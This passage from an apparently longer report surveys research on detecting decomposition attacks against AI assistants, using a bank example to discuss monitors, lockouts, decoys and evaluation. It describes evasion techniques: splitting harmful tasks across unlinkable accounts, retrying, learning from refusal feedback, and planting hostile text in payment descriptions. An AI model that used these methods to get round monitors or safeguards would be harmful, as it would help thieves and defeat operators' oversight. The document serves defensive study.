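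The 3.5 per cent figure comes from public chatbot conversations, and Sabolić and colleagues didn't try to reduce it, for example by improving the judge's instructions. Attacks adapted to clustering succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. That result applies to defences that group requests by embedding. The study didn't test defences that link accounts by other evidence, such as a shared card or device.

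### When the pieces don't resemble each other

Rewordings of one request tend to fall into one cluster, but the pieces of a divided task may not. A thief might ask how the bank confirms a new phone number and, in a separate request, which payments need no second check. An ordinary embedding could place the two requests far apart.

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together. They used other models to split about 8,700 harmful goals into harmless-looking questions, and set some of the goals aside for testing. Training pulled the pieces of each goal towards each other and towards a plain statement of the goal, and pushed harmless requests away. TwinGate uses no account data and blocks a new request if it is close enough to any earlier request from any user.

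Popular questions would cause problems for such a system, so TwinGate has a second model that received no such training. If this model finds that a request means almost the same as an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier verdict. For example, once TwinGate has allowed a common question about payday, it also allows later versions of that question.

TwinGate caught at least one piece of more than 76 per cent of the goals that were not in its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at piece 2.65. The first piece always gets through unless something related has already arrived. When Sun and colleagues required three matching requests instead of one, the share of goals caught fell from 77 to 51 per cent and the average first block moved to piece 4.11.

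TwinGate also reduced the success rate of an automated splitting attack from about 99 to 9 per cent, and versions of the attack adapted to the detector reached at most 18 per cent. Sabolić and colleagues' figure of 100 per cent is compatible with these results because they tested different attacks on a different defence. Other attackers could still exceed 18 per cent against TwinGate.

Speed is less of an obstacle. On four graphics processors, TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second, and 99 per cent of them took less than 300 milliseconds. One 40-gigabyte processor could store six million past requests, about twelve days of the bank's traffic. By merging similar entries, TwinGate stayed nearly as accurate when it had room for only a quarter of the traffic, even if attackers left long gaps between the pieces of an attack.

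At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the bank would still block up to 1,000 harmless requests a day. The test contained no repeated harmless questions, so it gives little evidence of how well the second model handles popular ones. The method also works only if the pieces contain some sign of their common goal. If honest customers send each piece just as often, the bank can't pick out the attacker's requests by their content, and there are proven limits on detection when it can't link the attacker's identities either.

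## What can no detector do if the attacker can retry under new identities?

Suppose a thief splits a plan into three questions for a bank's assistant: how the bank confirms a new phone number, which payments need no second check, and how soon a customer can cancel a transfer. The thief asks each question from a different account, and nothing connects the accounts. Honest customers ask the same questions, so every control allows them. The thief then combines the answers outside the assistant.

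Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, worked out the best that any monitor can do against attacks like this. Their argument depends on the difference between a linked group and a pool, which they call an "access coalition". A pool is the set of requests whose answers end up with one party, whether or not the service can connect them. The service sees linked groups but never pools, so this thief's single pool appears to it as three separate linked groups.

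A linked group can also contain several pools. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in a Beijing office building who forward their customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. A monitor that grouped requests by account would combine requests from unrelated customers, and several harmless tasks might look like one attack split into parts.

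### Two worlds with the same log

If three honest customers who never meet asked the thief's three questions in the same words, from the same accounts and at the same times, they would leave the same decision log as the thief.

A monitor that receives the same input on both days, and draws the same random numbers if it uses any, makes the same decisions. It therefore treats the thief exactly as it treats the three customers. If it allows all three questions, the attack succeeds on the thief's day, and no analysis of the log can distinguish that day from the one with no attack.

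More computing power doesn't help, because embeddings, summaries, risk scores, a language model's judgement and a draft of the answer all come from the requests, so they are also the same on both days. An output filter could remove part of an answer, which would make it less useful to everyone, but it couldn't tell where the answer was going.

The proof doesn't make the two days equally likely. If divided attacks usually come from new accounts, for example, Sun and colleagues allow a monitor to use that correlation and any others like it. Detection is hard when harmless requests for the same pieces of information arrive in the same way as the attacker's, but come from people who want one piece and never combine it with the rest.

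### The price of blocking a piece

The bank can still stop the thief by refusing to answer one of the three questions for everybody. The thief needs all three answers, so the bank can pick the question that honest customers ask least often and refuse the fewest honest requests.

To find the best possible trade-off, Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal monitor with the full history, exact linked groups, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplies. Its performance depends on a quantity they call d. Each task that the service wants to prevent has a piece that accounts for the smallest share of comparable harmless errands, and d is the sum of those shares across all the tasks. An errand is one honest user's attempt to get one piece, including any retries.

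Suppose the bank wants to prevent two tasks, each with three pieces. The first task's pieces account for 30, 20 and 6 per cent of comparable harmless errands, and the second's for 25, 15 and 4 per cent. The smallest shares are 6 and 4 per cent, so d is 0.10. Always blocking those two pieces would stop both tasks and turn away 10 per cent of the errands. If the bank is willing to turn away only 1 per cent, it can block the two pieces only a tenth of the time, so at least 90 per cent of attacks succeed.

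A small d is good for the defender. If each task has a piece that honest people almost never need, the bank can block those pieces and affect few honest people. It also helps when tasks share a piece, because blocking that piece disrupts more than one task. The simple formula leaves out this advantage.

### What retries do to the limit

Let b be the share of comparable harmless requests that the service blocks, and R the number of attempts allowed for each piece. The result for an ideal monitor is then:

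Least achievable attack success = max(0, 1 − b / (d(R − (R − 1)b)))

With b at 0.01 and d at 0.10, the formula gives these results.

| Attempts allowed per piece | Least achievable attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 16 | 99.4% |

Retries make the thief more likely to succeed because stopping someone who tries five times takes five blocks. Suppose honest customers bring 10,000 comparable errands, of which 1,000 need one of the two rare pieces. With one attempt each, the 1 per cent limit allows 100 blocks, enough to stop a tenth of those 1,000 errands. With five attempts each, about the same number of blocks stops only 20. The monitor can't distinguish the thief's errand from the others, so it stops the thief only 2 per cent of the time.

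This increase depends on how the bank counts the harm to customers. The formula counts every blocked request, including honest customers' retries, and assumes those customers are as persistent as the attacker. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts only errands that fail completely. If the bank accepts a 1 per cent failure rate for errands, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve stays at 90 per cent however many attempts it allows. But with five attempts, that policy blocks about 4.8 per cent of comparable harmless requests.

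The 90 per cent figure is therefore more robust than the rise to 98 per cent, and it is high enough that the bank couldn't rely on the monitor alone.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test the argument, Sun and colleagues generated forbidden programming tasks that ran only in a sandbox. Two commercial models had to refuse each complete task. The attacker's own, weaker model had to fail at the task alone but succeed when given a commercial service's answers to the separate pieces. Of 491 tasks, 262 passed. The others failed because the pieces or the assembled program didn't work, so splitting a task can fail even without a defence.

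The main set contained the 91 tasks for which every piece had at least ten comparable harmless requests. It had 365 pieces and 11,393 harmless requests, and a program checked that the answers to those requests did the same job as the attacker's. The test also rotated which request supplied the attacker's answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising one style of wording.

Sun and colleagues limited false blocks to 1 per cent of comparable harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. The table gives results for one attempt per piece on the 21 tasks they set aside for evaluation.

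| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Comparable harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Filter that looks at words and letters | 94.6% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a published safety model | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of the clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% |
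| Judge with neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of pieces, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |

The first of the ten policies is no defence, so the test compares nine defences. None of them stopped the attacks while staying within the limits.

The last detector had exact information about which piece of a task each request supplied, which no real service has. It treated all users as one person and blocked any request that would complete a task. This stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of the comparable harmless requests. When Sun and colleagues gave it a separate record for each group of linked accounts, it blocked nothing and every attack succeeded, because each piece came from a new account.

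The proof and the policy with perfect knowledge are better evidence for the limit than the results for the adapted TwinGate and clustering monitors. All the language-model judges used the same small model. Four of them read only the first 400 characters, and every comparable harmless request began with the same text, so they almost never reached the actual request. The adapted TwinGate read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. After Sun and colleagues corrected this, it still blocked nothing within the limits, but the original systems might do better with stronger models and complete inputs.

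### One retry, and an attacker who learns

A separate check used two simple defences to see whether the test could show that a defence works. When the attacker had one attempt per piece, the word-and-letter filter held attack success to an average of 8.75 per cent, and matching requests to known pieces held it to zero. With one retry, both figures rose to about 99 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker who used a standard learning algorithm to choose among a fixed set of ways to present a request. The attacker saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Across 3,072 settings, this attacker succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who kept to a single approach and 99.8 per cent for one who knew in advance how often each approach would pass.

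The defender learns much less from the same verdicts, because the bank can't tell from a block whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer. But the simulation favours the attacker, because its controls never change. If the bank updated its filter, some of what the attacker had learned would be out of date, though the attacker could start learning again.

### How common are the harmless lookalikes?

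The limit is severe only if enough honest people ask for every piece. A second test used tasks new to the defences, and its sparsest version had only one comparable harmless request for each attack request. In that version, the judge with a running summary held attack success to 40 per cent when the attacker had one attempt per piece, but success rose to 84 per cent with five attempts.

Comparable requests may also be a tiny part of a service's traffic. On the second set of tasks, the policy with perfect knowledge blocked about 25 per cent of comparable requests. If these made up 0.061 per cent of the bank's 500,000 daily requests, as in one of the simulated traffic mixes, there would be about 305 a day and the policy would wrongly block about 78, which a bank might accept. If they made up 5 per cent, as in another mix, it would wrongly block about 6,400 a day.

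Sun and colleagues warn that averaging over unrelated traffic can make a monitor's burden on users look small. That burden falls on customers who have a legitimate reason to ask. A real bank's monitor would do worse than this one, because no bank has a complete list of forbidden tasks or perfect knowledge of their pieces.

The proof also assumes that the attacker's accounts look like honest ones. If honest customers used long-established accounts and the attacker used new ones, a monitor could block new accounts that ask for the critical pieces. In calculations on the main set, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8 per cent of comparable harmless requests. When honest users also used new accounts each time, the share of harmless requests blocked was 17.5 per cent.

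Retries reduce this advantage too. With false blocks limited to 1 per cent, attack success in the favourable case rose from 37 per cent after two attempts to 92 per cent after sixteen. Sun and colleagues also drew 800 random arrangements of honest users' accounts between these extremes. Median attack success across them was 80 per cent with one attempt and 99 per cent with sixteen.

Nobody knows which arrangement is typical. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* uses invented arrangements because public data doesn't show who pools answers or which accounts belong together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attackers who copy a model through many accounts, had a similar problem. It used network addresses in place of accounts, which counted people who shared an address as one person and counted one person using a VPN (a service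 that hides a user's real address) as several. It also excluded accounts with little activity, which a patient attacker would use.

### Are new identities really cheap and unconnected?

New accounts are cheap on many services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) tracks what sellers charge to pass the text-message check that a new account usually needs. Over a year, the average price was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. When the researchers bought checks for American Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of those from one large seller worked, compared with more than 90 per cent of those from another.

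In the second test, an attack with no defense in place needed an average of 3.45 requests, each from a new account. At those prices, the text-message checks for one attack would cost the attacker about 35 cents in the UK and $17 in Japan. A bank that verifies identity documents makes new accounts much more expensive, but an attacker can steal existing ones.

The advertised price can also overstate what an attacker pays, because one phone number may serve several accounts. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a phone number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account costs a further c, the cost per account is K/m + c when every number is used for all m accounts. Using published prices from 2013 and 2014 and five accounts per number, they found that assuming a separate number for each account overstated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6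 to 4.3.

An attacker can save money by using one phone number for several accounts, but the shared number links them. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which 58 per cent of the abusive accounts used numbers that supported at least five accounts. An attacker who wants accounts with nothing in common has to give up much of the saving.

Large attackers often leave such links. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in three distillation campaigns, which together generated more than 16 million exchanges. It connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Cheap accounts can therefore sometimes be linked. But the count includes only the accounts Anthropic connected, so the number it missed is unknown.

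### Why clustering can still work

The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues built caught attacks spread over many accounts, but this doesn't contradict the proof. Its tests mixed forbidden hacking exercises with ordinary coding and web tasks, so a group of related hacking requests was suspicious regardless of who would receive the answers.

TwinGate, earlier work also led by Bowen Sun, had an easier comparison as well. It took harmless requests from general collections of instructions and didn't match them to the pieces of the attacks, so a request close to several pieces of one harmful goal was unusual. In the later study, harmless users asked for exactly those pieces.

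In the later study, five of eight scoring methods separated requests for pieces of forbidden tasks from unrelated traffic very well, with scores of 0.969 to 0.989 (0.5 is guessing). But once Sun and colleagues removed the shared opening text, all eight scored between 0.49 and 0.54 at separating the original attack requests from comparable harmless ones. A monitor can detect an unusual subject even when it can't distinguish the attackers from other people asking about it, so clustering is most useful where few honest customers ask for the pieces.

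### What gets round the limit

Reliable links between accounts would remove the problem, because the monitor could block only the last piece the attacker needs, and no honest customer would lose an answer. Real links are less certain, but a shared payment card or device adds information that the text of the requests doesn't contain. A later fraud report that identifies some of the accounts also adds information, although it may arrive after the theft.

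Making new identities harder to get limits how often an attacker can retry. This isn't enough by itself, because in the example the attack already succeeded 90 per cent of the time with a single attempt. It works much better when honest customers have established accounts, as most of a bank's customers do. Someone who steals an old account also gets its good history, so the bank has to protect logins too.

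Some ways of raising the cost of new accounts cost honest users more than attackers. Maleki and colleagues calculated the effects on an attacker who needed 60 accounts, at the higher SIM price. Adding one cent to the price of a single verification code would cost an honest newcomer one cent and the attacker nothing, because the attacker used shared SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number would raise the attacker's cost from $5.38 to $8.74 and leave the newcomer's unchanged, but it would also burden families or businesses with several accounts on one number.

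Unlike a detector, authorisation checks what each customer has a right to do. If a theft requires the assistant to read a stranger's payments, the bank's tool check can block that step for every account that doesn't own them. Honest customers don't need that step, so its contribution to d is zero, and new identities and retries don't help unless one of those identities has the necessary rights. A stolen login for the victim's account would still pass this check.

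The limit applies to answers that people can take away and combine elsewhere. A service has more control when the harmful step has to happen inside its own systems. The thief can combine three answers at home, but still has to move the money through a bank transfer. At that point, a control can check the payee, the amount and any recent change of phone number, however many accounts the thief used to get the plan.

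## What should the system do once it suspects an attacker?

A bank that suspects a customer can slow, restrict, question or ban them. The customer learns something from any of these responses, so the bank's choice also affects what an attacker tries next.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculated how much this feedback helps. If each reply reveals at most I bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a chance ε of failure, the attack needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, the minimum is about 660 queries at 0.01 bits per reply and about 66 at 0.1 bits.

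Their experiments used seven models and attacks that adapted to each reply. The attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw the model's probabilities for each word, and a few dozen when the attacker saw its reasoning. The tests varied what the model displayed but not how it worded refusals, so they support the principle more than any particular notice. They also show why a bank should set attempt limits and disclosure together, since at 20 attempts a day an attacker needs 50 days to make a thousand queries but only two days to make 40.

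### The same refusal from every control

In the bank's example log, a fixed notice after 0.1 seconds could only have come from the input filter. Standard wording makes a control easy to identify. To count a filter's blocks separately from the refusals of the model behind it, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) searched for the filter's fixed message. The count was exact, and an attacker can use the same search to tell which control blocked a request.

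The bank could therefore send the same notice for every block, in place of the model's own refusals and the tool check's apologies. It could also hold each notice until six seconds after the request arrived, which is how long the output filter took. A random delay would work less well, because an attacker who repeats a request can average it out. If the bank blocks 10,000 requests a day, its customers would together wait up to 16 more hours a day. During each delay, the bank can run the controls that the block skipped.

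Uniform notices hide the partial progress that let the earlier step-by-step attacker succeed in about 40 tries instead of 10,000, but they also hide information that honest customers need.

### How much should a refusal explain?

If the assistant says only that it can't help, the customer whose mother lost £400 won't know whether to reword her question, phone the bank or give up. She also can't easily appeal against the decision without knowing the reason for it. The argument for vague refusals is that any explanation that helps her may also help a thief.

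Whether explaining a refusal helps an attacker depends on what the explanation contains. If a bank says that customers can see payments only on their own accounts, a thief gains almost nothing, because rewording the request doesn't change who owns the account. If the bank says that a message scored 0.52 for fraud, the thief can reword it and see whether the score falls. The bank should also give the first explanation for accounts that don't exist, or its refusals will reveal which account numbers are real.

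*FORK* (2026) uses this distinction in a defence that learns from past attempts. A language model reviews the message the user saw and separates facts that were unnecessary or exploitable from those that helped an honest task recover. The model is instructed to write specific principles about messages, not general advice to reveal less.

Counting completed tasks may not settle the dispute. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested six sets of defences on three pairs of hostile and harmless tasks, for a total of 72 runs. With each set of defences, two of the six harmless runs succeeded by the paper's strict measure, but the refusals differed. Six runs is a very small sample, but the result suggests that users can have quite different experiences even when the completion rate stays the same.

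A bank can reasonably explain more once it has checked who is asking. A customer's claim of permission is a poor substitute for that check. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused security defenders more often when they said they were authorised, possibly because attackers often say the same. It argues for authorisation that is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role. The bank could ask the customer to confirm their identity on a registered phone, then tell them which rule applied and how to dispute it. An attacker would then have to risk a verified identity to get each set of explanations. Some thieves are genuine customers, so the bank should still keep its scores and thresholds secret.

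### Delays, limits and locked sessions

Slowing attackers down is an old idea. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) describes tarpits, which delay network replies to hold up an attacker's scouting. A chatbot could make users wait one second after their first block and double the wait each time. An honest customer blocked twice would wait three seconds in total, while an attacker would wait 17 minutes over ten blocks and 12 days over twenty. But an attacker with 20 accounts could make ten attempts on each in the same 17 minutes, so when there is good evidence that accounts are linked, the wait should apply to the whole group.

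The system can set a firmer limit by locking the session after a few blocks. The best evidence on this comes from *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025). Gandalf is an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a language model. Over five weeks in late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned players to different models and tasks, and varied the order of the defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players.

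They then selected winning sessions in which the final prompt got past every defence, ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences again and counted the blocks. A lock after three blocks by the combined defence would have stopped 75 per cent of these attacks, because the players' earlier prompts would already have triggered it. But the players never faced this lock, and a real attacker might stop after two blocks and open a new session. The 75 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for a service where that is easy.

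Pfister and colleagues also estimated the effect on honest users. The combined defence wrongly blocked between 1.9 and 11 per cent of ordinary prompts, depending on the model. On 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, such as questions about ciphers and passwords, it blocked between 26 and 42 per cent. They simulated the honest sessions and treated each block as independent of the last.

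If blocks are independent and a control blocks 2 per cent of honest requests, locking a conversation after three blocks stops about one in 1,200 honest ten-request conversations. If the control blocks 30 per cent, the lock stops 62 per cent of them. Assuming independence makes the first figure too low. If a first block raises the chance of a second to 40 per cent, as in the earlier example, the lock stops 2.9 per cent of honest conversations. For the bank, that is about 1,450 a day instead of 43.

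The researchers choose the limit on blocks that maximises (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of honest sessions that finish without interruption, and λ is the weight given to honest users. With λ at 0.4 and the suspicious-looking prompts, the best limit was two blocks. Neither Q nor R reflects how many honest customers there are for each attacker, so a bank has to allow for that ratio when it chooses λ.

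### Stricter thresholds and fewer tools

The bank could instead lower the input filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 for the suspected account only, so other customers would notice nothing. At 0.25, the filter would have blocked requests 4, 5, 7 and 8 and still let through the question about opening hours. However, an attacker with a second account could send the same message from both and discover that the bank suspected the first.

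Stricter instructions can shorten the model's answers even when it doesn't refuse, a drawback that is harder to notice. In the Gandalf tests, a strong defensive prompt cut GPT-4's median answer to about 85 per cent of its undefended length, even for requests that the model didn't refuse.

Removing a tool limits the damage directly, because no wording can make the assistant use a tool it doesn't have. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* describes a set of defences that refuses an agent's web and command-line calls after the agent tries to read a named sensitive file. The rule checks the file's name, so it can miss the same file under another name. The bank could switch off the transactions tool for a suspected customer, who would still see their own payments in the app. This is one of the least inconvenient restrictions for an honest person, provided the app offers another way to do the same thing.

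### Answers that only look like success

The system can send a decoy answer, which gives the attacker false feedback. An attack program stops searching once it scores a decoy as a successful attack. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), when the model refuses a request, a second model writes a reply that looks like a successful attack but contains nothing harmful, and a third model checks whether the fake is convincing.

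Tests of the decoys covered six models, four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. On one collection, decoys cut the success rate of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, from 77 to 13 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini. On another collection and a different model, the rate fell only from 79 to 69 per cent. An output filter alone held X-Teaming to between 8 and 26 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini, and adding decoys lowered that to 2 per cent or less.

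All these attackers were programs that relied on an automated judge. A person who tried to use the answer would probably notice that it was worthless. The decoys appear only after a refusal, and the test of side effects used an instruction-following benchmark, so it barely tested what happens to honest people whom the model wrongly refuses. These people would receive an invented answer and might believe it. A bank can't send customers invented account information, so this defence suits it badly.

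*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses vague and misleading replies to keep attackers talking. In tests built around 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations, attack success was 69 per cent lower on average than with other defences. The paper's measure of the resources attackers wasted rose by 149 per cent.

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) sends suspicious requests to a separate model that resembles the main one. During a simulated flood of requests, this cut the main model's workload, measured in tokens, by 97.8 per cent. The substitute gave equivalent answers to 92.9 per cent of the harmless requests that a judge could compare, so an honest person sent there by mistake would often lose little. The first version diverted 9 of 30 legitimate questions about defending computer systems, but after training on similar questions it diverted only one. A substitute without access to customer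 data would protect account 4471, but it would be less useful against someone seeking dangerous knowledge, because a faithful copy might provide that knowledge.

Attackers can also learn to expect decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking agent that recognised 97 per cent of a set of fake systems when its instructions listed the clues to look for, compared with 19 per cent when they did not.

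### Updating filters from captured attempts

The system can also use blocked requests to improve its defenses. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a system in which a small model rewrites each prompt before the main model receives it. Whenever the main model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and learns to produce refusals more reliably. It updates after every five inputs. Because successive attack prompts tend to resemble each other, it shrinks updates that point in the same direction as earlier ones.

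PAIR, a program that rewrites failed attacks, succeeded against the undefended Llama 3 model 98 per cent of the time. Defensive rewriting alone reduced this to 61 per cent, and adding online learning reduced it to 31 per cent. On harmless tasks, the main model's output was on average slightly closer to the reference answers with the defence than without it. This average could hide a serious problem, because if the main model wrongly refuses a harmless question, the system treats the question as harmful and may refuse it more firmly next time.

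In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues describe a filter that learns from unfamiliar prompts, which it identifies by measuring how far each prompt lies from its training examples. Across ten kinds of jailbreak, it reached its best performance after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, an existing filter. On ordinary prompts it kept an F1 score of 85 per cent, against 80 per cent for the better LlamaGuard model.

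The updates contained only known jailbreaks, so the test shows how the filter learns from attacks but not how it learns from unusual honest requests. One of the ten kinds of jailbreak translated harmful prompts into Zulu. A filter trained this way might start blocking harmless requests written in Zulu, and a test on ordinary English prompts wouldn't reveal this.

The 2024 paper *Rapid Response* proposed fixing filters quickly after seeing a few examples of a new attack. In Cisco's production system, which Swanda and colleagues describe, analysts first write a signature, a rule that matches specific text patterns, while the slower work of retraining a model continues. They run the signature against all their stored prompts, test it with the full set of filters, and release it to customers gradually. If it blocks legitimate work, they can return to the previous version at once. Because a signature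 is narrow, an attacker may evade it by rewording the attack, but its effect on honest users is easier to predict.

*FORK* is more cautious about adding rules. Its instructions require evidence from a breach or a near miss, and forbid a new security rule based on an attack that the defence has already stopped. Online learning, by contrast, learns from every refusal. For the bank, the cautious policy seems better for permanent changes. Request 8 calls for a correction because it got past the tool check, but requests 1 to 3 don't, because the input filter blocked them.

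### Should the bank ban accounts at once or in batches?

An immediate ban stops the account from doing more harm, but it also shows the attacker which request led to the ban. If the bank finds 20 linked accounts and closes them one by one, the attacker can learn from up to 20 separate bans. Waiting until Friday to close them all together gives the attacker only one chance to learn, but leaves some accounts open for days. In Anthropic's experience with distillation, traffic moved to a second pool of accounts after a ban, which suggests that closing only part of a network achieves little.

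The choice depends on how much harm one more request could do. The bank should act immediately if the next request could expose a stranger's payments. A company whose model someone is slowly copying risks less by waiting. As a middle option, the bank can remove the dangerous tool from all 20 accounts while it investigates, though the attacker may notice.

A person should make the final decision, because a ban is hard to undo and an automatic flag is often wrong. Reviewing flags requires staff. If the monitor raises 50 false alarms a day and each takes ten minutes to check, one analyst would spend more than eight hours a day on them.

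### A graded response to the eight requests

The bank should use a response if it expects the response to save more than it costs. This is the case when p/(1 − p) is greater than C/B, where p is the chance that the customer is an attacker, B is what the response saves if they are, and C is what it costs if they aren't.

Suppose stopping a thief saves £1,000. A short wait costs an honest customer 10p, an identity check £2, a locked assistant £50 and a wrongful ban £1,000. The wait is then worthwhile when the odds that the customer is a thief reach 1 to 10,000, the check at 1 to 500, the lock at 1 to 20, and the ban only at even odds. The next table applies these invented costs to the earlier chain of verdicts. It assumes one attacker in 100,000 customers and leaves out request 6 because it is a separate task.

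| Request | Odds of an attacker | Response | Who decides | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 3,000 | One-minute wait and an offer of help by phone | A program | The wait ends by itself after the minute |
| 4 | 1 to 300 | Transactions tool off until an identity check | A program | The customer passes the check |
| 8 | 1 to 3 | Assistant locked, but the rest of the app still works | A program locks it and an analyst decides on a ban | A second analyst hears an appeal |

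At request 3, nearly everyone with this record is honest, so the bank offers help as well as a delay. The identity check at request 4 would stop many people using a stolen login, but it doesn't stop this thief, who is a real customer. The tool comes back on, and when the tool check blocks request 5, the bank explains that customers can see only their own accounts. That gives an honest customer a reason to stop or to phone, but the thief tries again at request 7.

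The odds for request 8 understate how serious it is, because the tool check allowed the call and a stranger's payments may have reached the model before the output filter stopped the reply. The program locks the assistant immediately, since a ninth request could arrive before anyone opens the case. The analyst then reads the messages, finds out which account the tool read, and decides whether to ban the customer. The bank also has to repair the tool check, whether or not it bans the customer.

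The lock notice should include a case number, what still works, and the rule the customer may have broken. An analyst who had no part in the first decision reads the conversation and the customer's explanation, ideally within a working day. If the appeal succeeds, the bank restores the assistant, removes the mistaken blocks from the customer's score, and reports them to the filter team as false positives. Attackers can appeal too, so the reply should include the outcome and the rule, but no scores.

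### When the suspicious account belongs to the victim

In a planted attack like the bunq test, these steps would punish the victim. If a bank locked accounts after such blocks, someone could lock 1,000 customers out of the assistant for €20 by sending each of them a €0.02 payment with a hostile description.

The bank should first check the source field in the decision log to see where the hostile text came from. If it came from a payment description, the bank does not change the customer's score. It removes the description from the model's input, answers the question again, and tells the customer what happened. It then searches other customers' sessions for text from the same sender and hides that text from the assistant.

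An analyst should investigate the sender's account and decide whether to close it, since the account could be stolen. The analyst should also check for links between the sender and recipient, because an attacker could send the hostile text to their own account from a second one and pass as the victim.

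## How can a team tell whether its detector works?

The odds behind the bank's responses came from invented block rates. Before relying on a detector, the bank needs to measure how it performs on a long stream of ordinary customers and a few attackers trying to avoid notice.

The team first has to decide whether to count requests, accounts or campaigns. The unit should match what the detector flags, and it affects how much a good result proves. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic. The samples came from only 24 weeks, and people in the same week react to the same events, so the result rules out only false alarm rates above about 12 per cent. If the samples were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent.

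### Replaying the log

The team then runs old decision logs through the detector in time order. At each request, the detector may use only what the bank knew at that moment, so a fraud report from May can't influence a flag in March.

The team should put all of a campaign's requests, including those from linked accounts, in either the training data or the test data, and test on a later period than it trained on. A common shortcut is to shuffle all the requests, train the detector on 80 per cent of them and test it on the rest. If an attacker sent 50 versions of one request, about 40 would end up in the training data, and the detector could catch the other ten just by recognising the wording. That wouldn't show whether it can catch the next attacker, who will use different wording.

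Sun and colleagues, in their study of unlinkable identities, split their data by whole families of similar tasks, using 30 families to train defences, 20 to let the attacker practise, 12 to set thresholds and 20 for the final test. But their harmless requests shared opening text, which let the word-and-letter filter tell them from the original attack requests almost perfectly. A bank could make a similar mistake if its staff wrote all the attacks and its customers supplied all the harmless requests, because the detector might learn to recognise the staff's writing style.

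### Adding known campaigns and fixing the threshold

Old logs contain few confirmed attacks, so the team inserts known campaigns into ordinary traffic, keeping each campaign's requests in their original order and spacing. Brown and colleagues did this with 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations. In its final test, *The Limits of Query Monitoring* ran each sample with and without the campaign and counted a detection only if the alarm sounded only in the run with the campaign. Otherwise, a false alarm that happened to sound during the campaign would have counted as a success.

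The proportion of attacker accounts in a test also has to be realistic. In that paper's main tests, the attacker controlled 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each sample. The same 50 accounts would make up 0.05 per cent of a service with 100,000 accounts. When the attacker's share was 2.5 per cent or less, none of the detectors combined a usable false-alarm rate with a good chance of catching the campaign.

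The team should set its thresholds on separate data and keep them fixed during the final test. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* developed its detectors on one set of weeks, then ran them once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. During development, one detector caught 36 to 42 per cent of campaigns padded with ordinary text, but it caught none in the later weeks. Another caught 44 to 48 per cent during development and 50 to 57 per cent in the later weeks. Without the final test, the two would have looked about equally good.

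Thresholds also go out of date. Those set once, using data from early weeks, raised alarms in 12 per cent of later harmless weeks, against a target of 1 per cent. Updating them from recent traffic helps, but a patient attacker can exploit the updates. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used for calibration, the most robust detector's catch rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent. A team can guard against this by keeping a frozen copy of older calibration data and checking how far the current threshold has moved from the one that data gives.

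### Why a replay can't show the attacker's next move

Replaying a log through a new detector can show that it would have flagged a particular request, but not what the attacker would have done next. Suppose the detector would have blocked request 4 in the bank's example log. The attacker wrote requests 5 to 8 after seeing the model refuse request 4. After a different response, the attacker might have given up, changed the wording or opened another account.

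Alfano and colleagues tested their monitor by replaying attacks that had succeeded against their model. The monitor reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without a flag from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But the attacker was an automated program that had never received feedback from the monitor. They point out that the result measures how well the monitor intercepts recorded attacks, but not how well it copes with an attacker who adapts.

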